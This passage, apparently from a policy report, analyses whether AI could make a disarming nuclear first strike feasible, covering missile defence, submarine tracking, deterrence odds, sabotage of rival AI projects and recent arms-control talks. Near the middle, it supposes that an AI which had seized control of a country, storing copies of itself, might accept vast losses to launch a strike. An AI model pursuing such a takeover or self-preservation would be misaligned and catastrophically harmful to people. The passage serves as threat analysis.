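Pimpale does not expect any defence to stop an intact arsenal, but he thinks one could do very well against a few dozen warheads. The arithmetic works if the attacker can build three good layers of defence that fail for unrelated reasons. He also thinks improved ground-based interceptors are highly likely to be able to handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. But to have even a 50 per cent chance of stopping all 320 warheads, they would need a 99.8 per cent chance of stopping each one, and no test has come close to showing that.

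The layers of a real missile defense are unlikely to fail independently. The same software may track targets for all of them, or a loss of satellites may blind them all. Failures in the boost phase also come in batches, because each missile that escapes releases all its warheads.

### What AI could improve

AI could help most in the boost phase by shortening the release time. Stein and colleagues found that cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the fleet needed against the four North Korean missiles from 9,141 to 3,830. Against the Chinese silo field, the fleet would shrink by about 30 per cent. But 15 seconds leaves no time for a person to decide, and an automatic system might attack a harmless space launch.

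In midcourse, the hardest task is telling warheads from decoys. A balloon decoy and a warhead follow the same path in space, so software has to look for small differences in heat, shape or spin. Pimpale suggests firing laser pulses at each object. Each pulse would vaporise a little of the surface, and the escaping vapour would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a heavy warhead.

Even good software would mistake some decoys for warheads and some warheads for decoys. Suppose a submarine's 84 warheads arrive among 840 decoys, and the software correctly dismisses 90 per cent of the decoys. The defence still has 168 objects to shoot at, twice the number of warheads. If the software also wrongly dismisses 2 per cent of the warheads, one or two will reach their targets without anyone firing at them. As with mobile launchers, developers could not train the software on decoys that the victim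 had kept secret.

Battle management means deciding which interceptor to fire at which target. Firing two interceptors at each of 84 warheads takes 168 in total. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success, the defence could get the same result with about 101 on average by firing one at each warhead, seeing which missed and firing again only at the surviving warheads. AI could make those decisions within seconds, though the interceptors would still need time to reach their targets.

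Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million. Its silo costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials, and AI would lower those costs much less. Designers could save on silos by putting many kill vehicles on one rocket, and an earlier American programme explored kill vehicles that weighed ten pounds (4.5 kilograms). Pimpale acknowledges that mass production depends on practical factory knowledge that AI may lack, and he allows three to five years for construction. The attacker could not keep this part of its preparations secret, because the victim would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit.

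### How the victim could still get through

The victim could respond with missiles that burn faster. Stein and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin's 1990 estimate that a missile with a 100-second burn would be only 5 per cent heavier. Shortening the burn from 190 seconds to 100 would force the attacker to put about five times as many interceptors in orbit. The victim could also give each warhead its own small engine, so that the warheads would separate as soon as the main engines stopped. Russia tested such a design in 2017.

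More warheads and decoys would strain the later layers. If two layers each stop 90 per cent of the warheads that reach them, doubling the number that survive a first strike from 100 to 200 would cut the chance of stopping them all from 37 per cent to 13 per cent. Existing missiles might have room for some of the extra warheads, but would then have less room for decoys.

The victim could open a gap in the defence by attacking the satellites. In CBO's design, only about 20 of the 7,800 interceptors are close enough to a given launch site to intercept a missile at any moment. If the victim destroyed those 20 just before it launched, others would take a few minutes to replace them, and the boost phase lasts only three to five minutes. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another American weapons laboratory, estimated that undefended Brilliant Pebbles would cost about 40 times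 as much as the small missiles needed to destroy them. Stein and colleagues think the anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested are much more expensive than that study assumed. Russia has also deployed lasers that can dazzle satellites, and American officials say it is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. An attacker would try to destroy the victim's ground-based anti-satellite weapons in its first strike, so the victim would have to hide them as carefully as its missile launchers.

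Cruise missiles avoid ballistic missile defences by flying close to the ground. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* found that systems built to hit warheads high above the atmosphere are ill-suited to stopping them. The version of Golden Dome that CBO priced in 2026 would add 35 regional sites to defend against cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Most cruise missiles need an aircraft or submarine to carry them within range, and few of these carriers might survive a first strike. Russia's Burevestnik is meant to avoid that problem by using a small nuclear reactor, which would give it almost unlimited range from a launcher deep inside Russia.

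Hypersonic glide vehicles separate from a missile and then steer through the upper atmosphere, which makes them hard to hit in midcourse. They are less of a problem for interceptors in orbit, which could hit the ordinary missile carrying them during its boost phase. They are also heavy, and Pimpale writes that a Sarmat could carry 16 ordinary warheads but only three gliders.

Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone, would carry a large warhead to an enemy's coast, and missile defences could not intercept it. Pimpale considers it the least credible of these threats because nobody outside Russia has confirmed that it works, it can reach only coastal targets, and an attacker might destroy the submarines that launch it. But he notes that Russia could also place one on the seabed in advance. Poseidon would take days to cross an ocean, so it would be useless for a surprise attack but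 could still be used to retaliate.

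## Whether a first strike could be certain enough

A leader who wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would need sensors, warheads, cyberattacks and interceptors to work together on the first attempt. Even if each performed well, the attack could still leave one submarine able to fire. Whether the leader would accept that risk depends on the odds of complete success and on how much retaliation they could tolerate.

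### A model of a strike on Russia

Lieber and Press write that disarming strikes had become impossible by the mid-1960s. Each superpower had too many weapons, on too many kinds of launcher, for the inaccurate missiles of the time to destroy. The idea of a disarming strike returned in the 1980s. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study which found that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos under generous assumptions.

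In *The End of MAD?* (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction), Lieber and Press (2006) argued that the United States was again close to being able to disarm Russia. They modeled a strike of 2,890 American warheads on 799 aimpoints, the exact spots targeted, and found that it could conceivably destroy Russia's entire long-range nuclear force. They assumed a surprise attack in peacetime, with Russia's mobile launchers in garrison and its submarines in port, and that Russia would not fire before the warheads landed.

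The strike assigned three or four warheads to each aimpoint. The table shows how much that helps if the warheads are spread evenly and fail independently. The success rates are illustrative and do not come from the 2006 model.

| Chance that each warhead succeeds | Aimpoints that survive, on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 70% |
| 95% | 0.04 | 96% |

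If the targets don't move, an attacker can make up for mediocre warheads by using more of them. Most of the criticism was about whether the targets would move.

In *Speaking of nuclear primacy*, Podvig (2006) objected that up to a quarter of Russia's mobile missiles were supposed to be in the field even in peacetime. He also thought that a period of tension would precede any attack, giving Russia time to disperse the rest. Lieber and Press replied that experts had told them of times when no mobile missiles were on patrol. But they agreed that a strike without warning was very unlikely and that a crisis alert would make Russia's forces less vulnerable. Their main concern was that Russia and China would respond to their own weakness by building more weapons and keeping them on higher alert.

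*The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (Blair and Chen, 2006) reports that during the Cold War the Pentagon told its commanders to be able to destroy 70 to 90 per cent of Soviet targets in each of four categories, one of which was nuclear forces. Even that was demanding, and in 1991 the war plan still aimed 69 warheads at a single radar north of Moscow, which interceptors defended. Planners generally regarded complete destruction as unrealistic and pursued damage limitation, which means destroying enough of an enemy's weapons to reduce the harm from a nuclear war. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examine whether the United States should keep that ability against China.

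Blair and Chen accepted that American submarine missiles could probably destroy Russia's missiles before Russia could launch them. But they estimated the margin at a few seconds to a few minutes, too little for a cautious planner to rely on.

The model is also 20 years old. Its strike used more warheads than the United States now deploys, which Kristensen and Korda put at 1,770. If each of those 1,770 had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, about six of the same 799 aimpoints would survive. The United States could load more warheads from storage, but Russia might notice. Striking China's new silos would require another 640 warheads.

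More recent work does not fill the gap. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* judged that technology could not yet remove either country's second-strike capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Targeting Project* (2026) aims to estimate how many targets the United States might attack in Russia and China. It describes the existing technical basis for sizing the American arsenal as "largely subjective, abstract, or hidden behind a wall of secrecy".

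### China's uncertain deterrent

For decades China relied on an arsenal that might not have survived a first strike. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in every case. Wu concludes that China set a very low standard for effective deterrence.

The reasoning behind that standard is that doubt about being able to prevent retaliation can deter an attacker, even if the attacker isn't certain that retaliation will come. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls this doubt "first strike uncertainty" and adds that it must be high enough to deter.

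Nobody attacked China, which is consistent with his argument but does not prove it, because Moscow and Washington may not have wanted to attack, whatever China's forces could do. China's leaders also no longer seem comfortable with so much uncertainty. In 2006 Lieber and Press described the country's nuclear modernisation as "glacial", but its arsenal is now growing quickly.

China's build-up also gives an attacker more to find out. Any projection of its arsenal has unknowns, including how many silos China will eventually build, how many it will load and how many warheads each missile will carry (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

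### Why near-success may not be enough

Suppose an attacker has to destroy ten submarines at sea and has the same chance *p* against each. If the outcomes are independent,

chance of destroying all ten = *p*^10.

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance of finding and sinking each submerged submarine to 99 per cent would be a remarkable achievement, but the attacker would still have a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one.

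Missile defence improves these odds. If *d* is the chance that the defence stops everything a surviving submarine fires, then

chance of escaping retaliation = (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)^10.

The table assumes that each surviving submarine fires 84 warheads, a full Russian load, and that each layer of defence stops 90 per cent of the warheads that reach it.

| Missile defence | 95% chance against each submarine | 99% chance against each submarine |
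|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| Two layers | 75% | 94% |
| Three layers | 96% | 99% |

This supports Pimpale's view that missile defence is what makes a disarming strike workable. Three good layers of defence help more than raising the chance of destroying each submarine from 95 to 99 per cent. But they are the hardest part of the strike to keep secret. Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons as, for example, a data centre in space. An attacker that relied on secrecy but could not hide its interceptors would face the odds in the top row.

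### Errors shared by the whole attack

In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because the same satellites, software and intelligence would guide the attack on every submarine. If *s* is the chance of a hidden fault that makes the whole search fail, then

chance of destroying all ten = (1 − *s*) × *p*^10.

Suppose one AI system tracks all ten submarines. It has a 4 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that makes it useless in the attack, and otherwise gives the attacker a 99 per cent chance of destroying each boat. The overall chance of destroying any one submarine is still about 95 per cent, but the chance of destroying all ten is 87 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the failures were independent.

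Shared errors therefore make complete success more likely for a given average chance of destroying each boat, but they also make failure much worse. If errors were independent, a failed attack would usually miss only one or two boats, and the attacker's defences might cope with those. If the tracking system failed altogether, all ten would survive, carrying up to 840 warheads. Better sensors would not help if they fed the same flawed software, because the flaw alone would keep the chance of complete success below 96 per cent.

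An attacker could build several tracking systems that work in different ways and compare their results. That would be expensive, and even systems designed by different teams might share the same mistakes if the teams used the same AI model.

### Peacetime and crisis

A rival's alert level changes the number of targets the attacker has to find. The table uses a hypothetical country with ten missile submarines and 100 mobile launchers. It assumes that the attacker destroys everything at a known base and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher in the field and each submarine at sea. The middle row uses Podvig's figure for mobile missiles on patrol.

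| Alert level | Submarines at sea | Launchers in the field | Chance of destroying them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, all launchers in garrison | 2 | 0 | 98% |
| Peacetime, a quarter of launchers on patrol | 2 | 25 | 76% |
| Crisis | 8 | 90 | 37% |

Pimpale regards a peacetime strike "out of the blue" as the most technically feasible kind. However, a leader would have the least reason to order such a strike. In a crisis, a leader might fear a nuclear attack enough to consider striking first, but by then the rival would probably have dispersed its launchers and submarines. A state could also guard against a peacetime strike by keeping more of its forces dispersed all the time, though this would cost more and cause more wear on equipment.

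The table considers an attack on only one country. Pimpale notes that NATO's mutual defence commitment might oblige Britain and France to retaliate if China attacked the United States. China would then have to destroy three countries' nuclear forces at once, including the British submarine that is always on patrol. Pimpale thinks it is extremely unclear whether Britain and France would honour the commitment, but an attacker could not count on them to stay out.

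### How much testing could prove

The odds above treat the success rates as known, but a real leader would have only estimates. The attacker cannot rehearse the whole strike, and statistics limit what even tests of the separate parts can show. If a system succeeds in *n* tests without a single failure, then, with 95 per cent confidence,

highest likely failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

An attacker might secretly check its predictions against 30 submarines as they returned to port. If every prediction was right, it could be confident only that its failure rate was below about 10 per cent. At a 10 per cent failure rate, it would have a 35 per cent chance of destroying all ten submarines. It would need about 300 checks without an error to be confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. The crews in these checks would also not know that anyone was tracking them, and would probably not have used the decoys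 their navy was saving for a war.

AI could simulate the attack millions of times, which would expose mistakes in timing and coordination. But if the simulation used the wrong map of a tunnel or the wrong password for a command network, every run would repeat the error. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. She doubted that the president would simply accept the claim.

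A leader might trust an AI's estimate that a first strike would succeed even if the estimate were flawed. Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so a flawed estimate of a 99 per cent chance of success is more dangerous than an accurate estimate of 60 per cent. The leader would feel the most pressure to trust the AI when a rival seemed about to catch up, since waiting for more tests would mean losing the opportunity.

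### How much retaliation deters

In the early 1980s, according to Podvig, the Soviet Union required a guaranteed ability to deliver 200 warheads in retaliation. By 2006 he thought "just a chance to deliver something" was enough for deterrence.

In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), a set of letters about the 2006 model, Tom Sauer, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, argues that one accurate weapon that an attacker cannot destroy is enough to deter the United States, because no American interest he could foresee would be worth the certain loss of a major city. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists six Chinese DF-5A missiles that each carry a single 4.5-megaton warhead, about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

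According to Blair and Chen, Lieber and Press reject the idea that the mere possibility of retaliation restrains a stronger state, because they see no historical support for it and much evidence against it.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Sauer's single weapon is certain to survive, while Lieber and Press are considering a leader who thinks that probably nothing will. A simple calculation connects them. Suppose a leader would regard retaliation as *R* times as bad as a successful strike would be good. Then the strike looks worthwhile only if

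chance of complete success > *R* ÷ (*R* + 1).

| Retaliation compared with the gain | Chance of complete success required | Chance required against each of ten submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Equally large | 50% | 93% |
| 10 times as large | 91% | 99% |
| 100 times as large | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 times as large | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The calculation assumes that there will be no nuclear war if the leader does nothing. A leader who expected the rival to attack soon would compare a first strike with being attacked rather than with peace, and might accept a lower chance of success.

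Moral restraint also matters, because even a successful strike might kill millions of people. The norm against using nuclear weapons is often called the nuclear taboo. Sauer cites as evidence that Colin Powell, the senior American general in the 1991 Gulf War, refused even to consider nuclear options when the defence secretary asked about them. Lieber and Press point instead to declassified records suggesting that in 1963 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, would have supported using nuclear weapons if China attacked India. Sauer replies that McNamara was comparing two military options, not advocating either.

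### Rulers and machines that fear losses less

Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments, and any country already at war, may be more willing to lose one or two cities, which corresponds to a lower value of *R* in the table. A ruler with a deep bunker who cared mainly about staying in power might consider the loss of a provincial city far less serious than an elected leader would.

There is little historical evidence that autocrats are more willing than democratic leaders to launch a nuclear first strike. Sauer sees no reason to think that Russian or Chinese leaders care less about the nuclear taboo than American ones do. Wu estimates that in 1984 China could not be sure of retaliating against the Soviet Union, yet the Soviet leadership did not attack. Autocrats also depend on armies, factories and a capital city, and a rival can aim its surviving missiles at whatever they value most.

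An AI that had taken control of a country might accept even greater losses. It could store copies of itself in many places and restore them after a war. If it aimed only to outlast its rivals, it might accept the destruction of nearly all its own side, provided its enemies lost everything. For such an AI, *R* could be well below one, and a strike with a 40 per cent chance of success might look attractive.

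But copies of an AI are useless without chips, electricity and people or robots to maintain them. Chip factories are few and take years to build, so retaliation against them might set an AI back severely. The argument also requires an AI that controls nuclear weapons and does not care about human lives, which is a much more extreme case than a government using AI to design its weapons. A nearer danger is that leaders whose economies relied on machines would need their citizens less and take more risks with those citizens' safety.

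### Where the main positions differ

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask what a state would gain by winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They are unsure whether nuclear deterrence would survive. If it did, the winner could prevail in distant proxy wars but could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival. If it failed, the winner could dictate terms to everyone else. The table compares their position with three others.

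| Who | What they expect | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A lead of a couple of years, or perhaps months, would be decisive | Superintelligence turns a short lead into decades of military progress, and robot factories build the results |
| Pimpale | A disarming strike becomes possible two to five years after a state gains a sufficient lead in AI | AI makes satellites and interceptors much cheaper, and the defender adapts too slowly |
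| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Deterrence will probably hold | Progress leaves rivals time to respond, and attackers want near-certainty |
| Goldstein and Salib | The fate of deterrence decides what winning the AI race is worth | A lead in AI brings dominance only if it can also disable nuclear arsenals |

Much of their disagreement is about how fast AI will improve and how soon factories could turn its designs into weapons, and less of it is about physics than the table might suggest. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves very suddenly, could change her conclusion, and Aschenbrenner expects something close to that.

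The size of the American lead over China is a particular problem for Pimpale's timetable. He puts it at seven months now. If it stayed that short, China would have AI as good as the AI that began the American programme seven months after the programme started, when it was still 17 to 53 months from being ready. He answers that the lead could grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and because companies may become better at keeping secrets.

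Governments may also misjudge who is ahead. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles from the air. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nothing comparable would reveal a rival's first superintelligence, and that any decisive lead in finding or hiding nuclear forces would probably be brief and hard to measure while it lasted. That might discourage a first strike, but it could also encourage an arms race.

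If the defender knows what is coming, Pimpale has the weaker case on its ability to adapt. Decoys, covered roads and new patrol routes need no advanced AI and could be ready quickly. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons depend on old, simple technology and that a threatened state could let more people order a launch. They also imagine a state threatening to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. This scenario is less convincing, because most models of nuclear winter attribute the cooling to soot from burning cities, and bombs in a remote place would produce much less soot.

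Pimpale's case is stronger if the attacker can keep its preparations secret. He also argues that an attacker with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next. But he acknowledges that a single spy could expose a secret programme.

Analysts also disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, finds it "almost impossible to envision" rational leaders attempting a disarming strike, even with AGI. He argues that even the best plan an AI could find would be a gamble, like Germany's invasion of France in 1940, which succeeded brilliantly but could have ended with the German army surrounded. His conclusion depends on nuclear weapons remaining easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. Aschenbrenner and Pimpale think AI could reverse both conditions.

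On a middle view, a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a state time. A first strike would remain too uncertain for years, and the state could use those years to build its own AI and protect its forces with it. A state without an AI industry could not make good use of the delay. Its richer rival could keep adding sensors and interceptors while weakening it economically, without needing a surprise attack. This would matter most for Russia, which has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States but, by Pimpale's account, no significant AI industry.

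## How rivals would react before the weapons exist

A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has to respond before that happens. If Russian leaders thought American AI would expose their submarines by 2035, they would have to act years earlier, with little evidence of whether the technology would work. They could build more warheads, put their forces on higher alert, sabotage the American programme or attack while they still had the means. Any of these could lead to war, even if the superweapon was never built.

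### Fear of a weapon that may never work

*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) describes how fear of a first strike can grow on both sides. A government that thinks new technology has made a first strike effective will buy more of that technology and behave more aggressively. Its rival may then conclude that an attack is coming and consider striking first, even if both governments have misjudged the technology.

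Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI makes rivals more likely to misjudge their relative strength, because they can't count it the way they count missiles or aircraft. Two governments could look at the same AI programmes and each conclude that their own side would win a war. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had broken into its systems.

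States can also react to false reports about weapons. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an alert that circulated in the US military in spring 2026. It wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. The incident did not involve either country's nuclear forces, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear stability.

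Ellison and colleagues list five ways to protect a second-strike capability: building more weapons, hiding them, moving them, hardening their shelters and letting more people order a launch. Hiding and hardening threaten nobody. Building more weapons gives the rival something new to fear, and it becomes very expensive as the attacker improves:

warheads needed = survivors wanted ÷ (1 − share destroyed).

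A state that wants 50 warheads to survive needs 500 if it expects to lose 90 per cent of them, and 1,000 if it expects to lose 95 per cent. At 99 per cent it needs 5,000, more than the United States or Russia stockpiles. A state that believed the most alarming forecasts about AI could not realistically make itself safe by building more warheads. Raising alert levels is cheaper and takes days instead of years, which makes it tempting despite the greater risk of an accidental launch.

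### When a preventive war looks worthwhile

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI could revive the temptation, especially if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate the others.

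Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for how much a state would have to gain before a nuclear first strike looked worthwhile:

gain needed = (cost of the attack + (1 − *p*) × damage from retaliation) ÷ *p*,

where *p* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. If the attack itself costs 1 and retaliation would do 100 units of damage, the gain has to exceed 102 when *p* is 50 per cent, but only about 2 when *p* is 99 per cent.

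The formula assumes that waiting is safe, which fits a stable Cold War standoff. It leaves out the fear that drives preventive war, which is that a state expecting to lose its deterrent also expects to be worse off if it waits. That expected loss can be subtracted from the numerator, and the last column of the table assumes a loss of 40.

| Chance of success | Gain needed if waiting is safe | Gain needed if waiting costs 40 |
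|---|---|---|
| 25% | 304 | 144 |
| 50% | 102 | 22 |
| 90% | 12 | none |
| 99% | 2 | none |

With a 90 per cent chance of success, the frightened state would attack even if it had nothing to gain, because it would lose 11 on average by attacking and 40 by waiting.

However, the state with the most to fear usually has the worst chance of disarming its rival with a first strike. Russia and China cannot find American submarines on patrol, so their chance of success, *p*, is close to zero and a disarming strike makes no sense, however frightened they are. The leading state has a better chance but less reason to be afraid, unless it expects its rival to catch up.

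The formula also assumes that leaders know *p*, that retaliation is all or nothing, and that they care only about the average outcome. It does not fit a limited attack on a rival's data centres, because the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the attack succeeded.

Tan reaches a different result for the race to artificial general intelligence, his main subject. An AI that escaped human control would harm the winner and the loser alike, so a state cannot avoid that damage by letting its rival go first. Suppose that deploying the AI costs 1 unit, a disaster would do 100 units of damage to each side, and the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Each state would then want to deploy first if the prize were worth more than 2 units, but the prize would have to exceed 102 to make up for the risk. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region".

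This result depends on the loser getting almost nothing. If a secure nuclear deterrent let the loser keep 40 per cent of the prize, the lower figure would rise from 2 to 10 under Tan's formula. Protecting rivals' deterrents might therefore slow the AI race as well as calm a nuclear crisis.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that cannot disarm its rival could try to stop the rival's AI project instead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether the state succeeded or lost control of its AI.

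Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

- Spies find out what the rival is building.
- Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training of an AI model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
- Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
- Missiles destroy the data centre.
- The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

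They argue that no state could reliably protect a large AI project from all this. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the cost of the project to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would work. They are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a determined programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. On the second point they cite a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash and an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

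In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that missile attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they recommend that states prepare better cyberattacks to avoid them. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary failure. A rival that doesn't recognize sabotage won't be deterred by it, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side to make its readiness to attack well known. That is difficult with cyberweapons, because a state that reveals too much about how it would get in gives its rival a chance to fix the weakness.

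Timing is another difficulty. An early attack would look unprovoked, and a late one might come after the rival had finished its model and stored copies elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to help states tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and they think the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to admit inspectors.

Sabotage would also have to be repeated. If each successful attack set a project back by two months, a rival would need six a year to keep the project from advancing. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff would be temporary and hope that states would use the time to agree on ways to check each other's work.

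MAIM might be least stable in Russia's case. According to Pimpale, Russia has no significant AI industry, so other states could not deter Russian sabotage by threatening to sabotage Russian AI. They would have to threaten something else, which could bring them closer to a military conflict.

### Coercion below nuclear war

A state with subnuclear dominance could extract concessions from its rival without attacking the rival's nuclear forces. It might use drones to turn back the rival's ships, shut down a port with a cyberattack, jam satellites or arm the rival's hostile neighbours. No single concession would be worth fighting a nuclear war to avoid, so the rival might give way each time and eventually lose a great deal. Strategists call this approach salami tactics.

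The risk to the stronger state accumulates as well. If each step independently had a 2 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear response, then

chance of at least one nuclear response = 1 − 0.98^*n*,

where *n* is the number of steps. It would be 18 per cent after ten steps and 45 per cent after 30. In practice the risk would probably rise as the weaker state ran out of things it could afford to lose. The stronger state might also become overconfident after several steps without a response.

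A weaker state can make coercion more dangerous. It could threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict, as NATO did during the Cold War when it feared it could not stop a Soviet invasion with conventional forces. Ellison and colleagues note that China has looked for conventional weapons that could do enough damage to deter an American nuclear attack.

Coercion would probably work best on matters the weaker state does not consider vital, such as trade terms or a distant ally. Taiwan is a much more dangerous case, because China considers it vital and a large share of the world's advanced chips are made there. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

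### China's build-up

China's nuclear build-up is the best current example of a state responding to fears about its deterrent. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that Beijing has always matched its arsenal to its main adversary. In the 1980s, it stopped expanding its arsenal once it thought it could retaliate against Soviet cities. After 2011, it came to see the United States as its main adversary, and then decided that its small force might not survive an American attack or get past American missile defences.

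China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now, an increase of roughly 11 per cent a year. At that rate it would have about 1,000 around 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly lower current figure of about 600, with more in production.

Zhang writes that Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force. That was years before anyone published the current arguments about AI superweapons, so AI cannot explain the original decision. But the case suggests how China might respond if AI made American sensors or interceptors much better.

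Many American officials and analysts interpret the build-up differently. Some think China wants as many weapons as the United States, or wants to coerce its neighbours. China said in its November 2025 white paper on arms control that it keeps its forces at the minimum it needs and will never join a nuclear arms race. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon called China's wider military build-up "historic". If Zhang is right, each country is treating the other's attempt to protect itself as preparation for an attack.

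### Reactions to Golden Dome

Rivals are reacting to Golden Dome before its orbiting interceptors have flown. China and Russia called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. Zhang expects the eventual size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds.

Russia has reacted to a weak defence before. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone as answers to American missile defences. At the time, the United States had far too few interceptors to stop Russia's arsenal. Russia was apparently preparing for the possibility that those defences would become much better.

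### Arms control after New START

New START expired in February 2026, ending the last limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked. They saw little agreement on what a new treaty should contain.

Those six months produced no treaty. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). A source told the newspaper that the two sides were not talking and that Russia saw no point in making more proposals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have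 Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

Russia is also watching for American warheads coming out of storage. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) quotes Russia's envoy in Geneva as saying that the United States had not announced an increase but had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use. The envoy has an interest in blaming Washington, but the worry is understandable because Russia no longer has a treaty that entitles it to American data.

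A more hopeful sign came in November, when Russian state media reported that Putin, Xi and Donald Trump had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks and had repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Even if the report is accurate, such a statement does not limit any weapon.

### The American–Chinese talks on AI

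The United States and China have made more progress in talks about AI than in talks about nuclear weapons. The main result of Trump and Xi's September 2026 summit in Washington was an agreement to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. The new term is a small sign that leaders may be becoming less dismissive.

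Xi and Trump still disagree about AI regulation. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards at the September summit and Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes much the same disagreement in November.

After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

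A working channel could still help in an emergency. If a Chinese data centre failed in suspicious circumstances, for example, the Chinese government could ask for an explanation before retaliating. But the talks have not publicly covered the sensors and interceptors that would threaten a nuclear deterrent most directly.

### Which limits could be verified

A limit is useful if the other side can detect cheating early enough to respond. The table compares what a rival could and could not see.

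| What the limit covers | What a rival could check | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors on the ground | The number of silos and large radars | How well the interceptors work |
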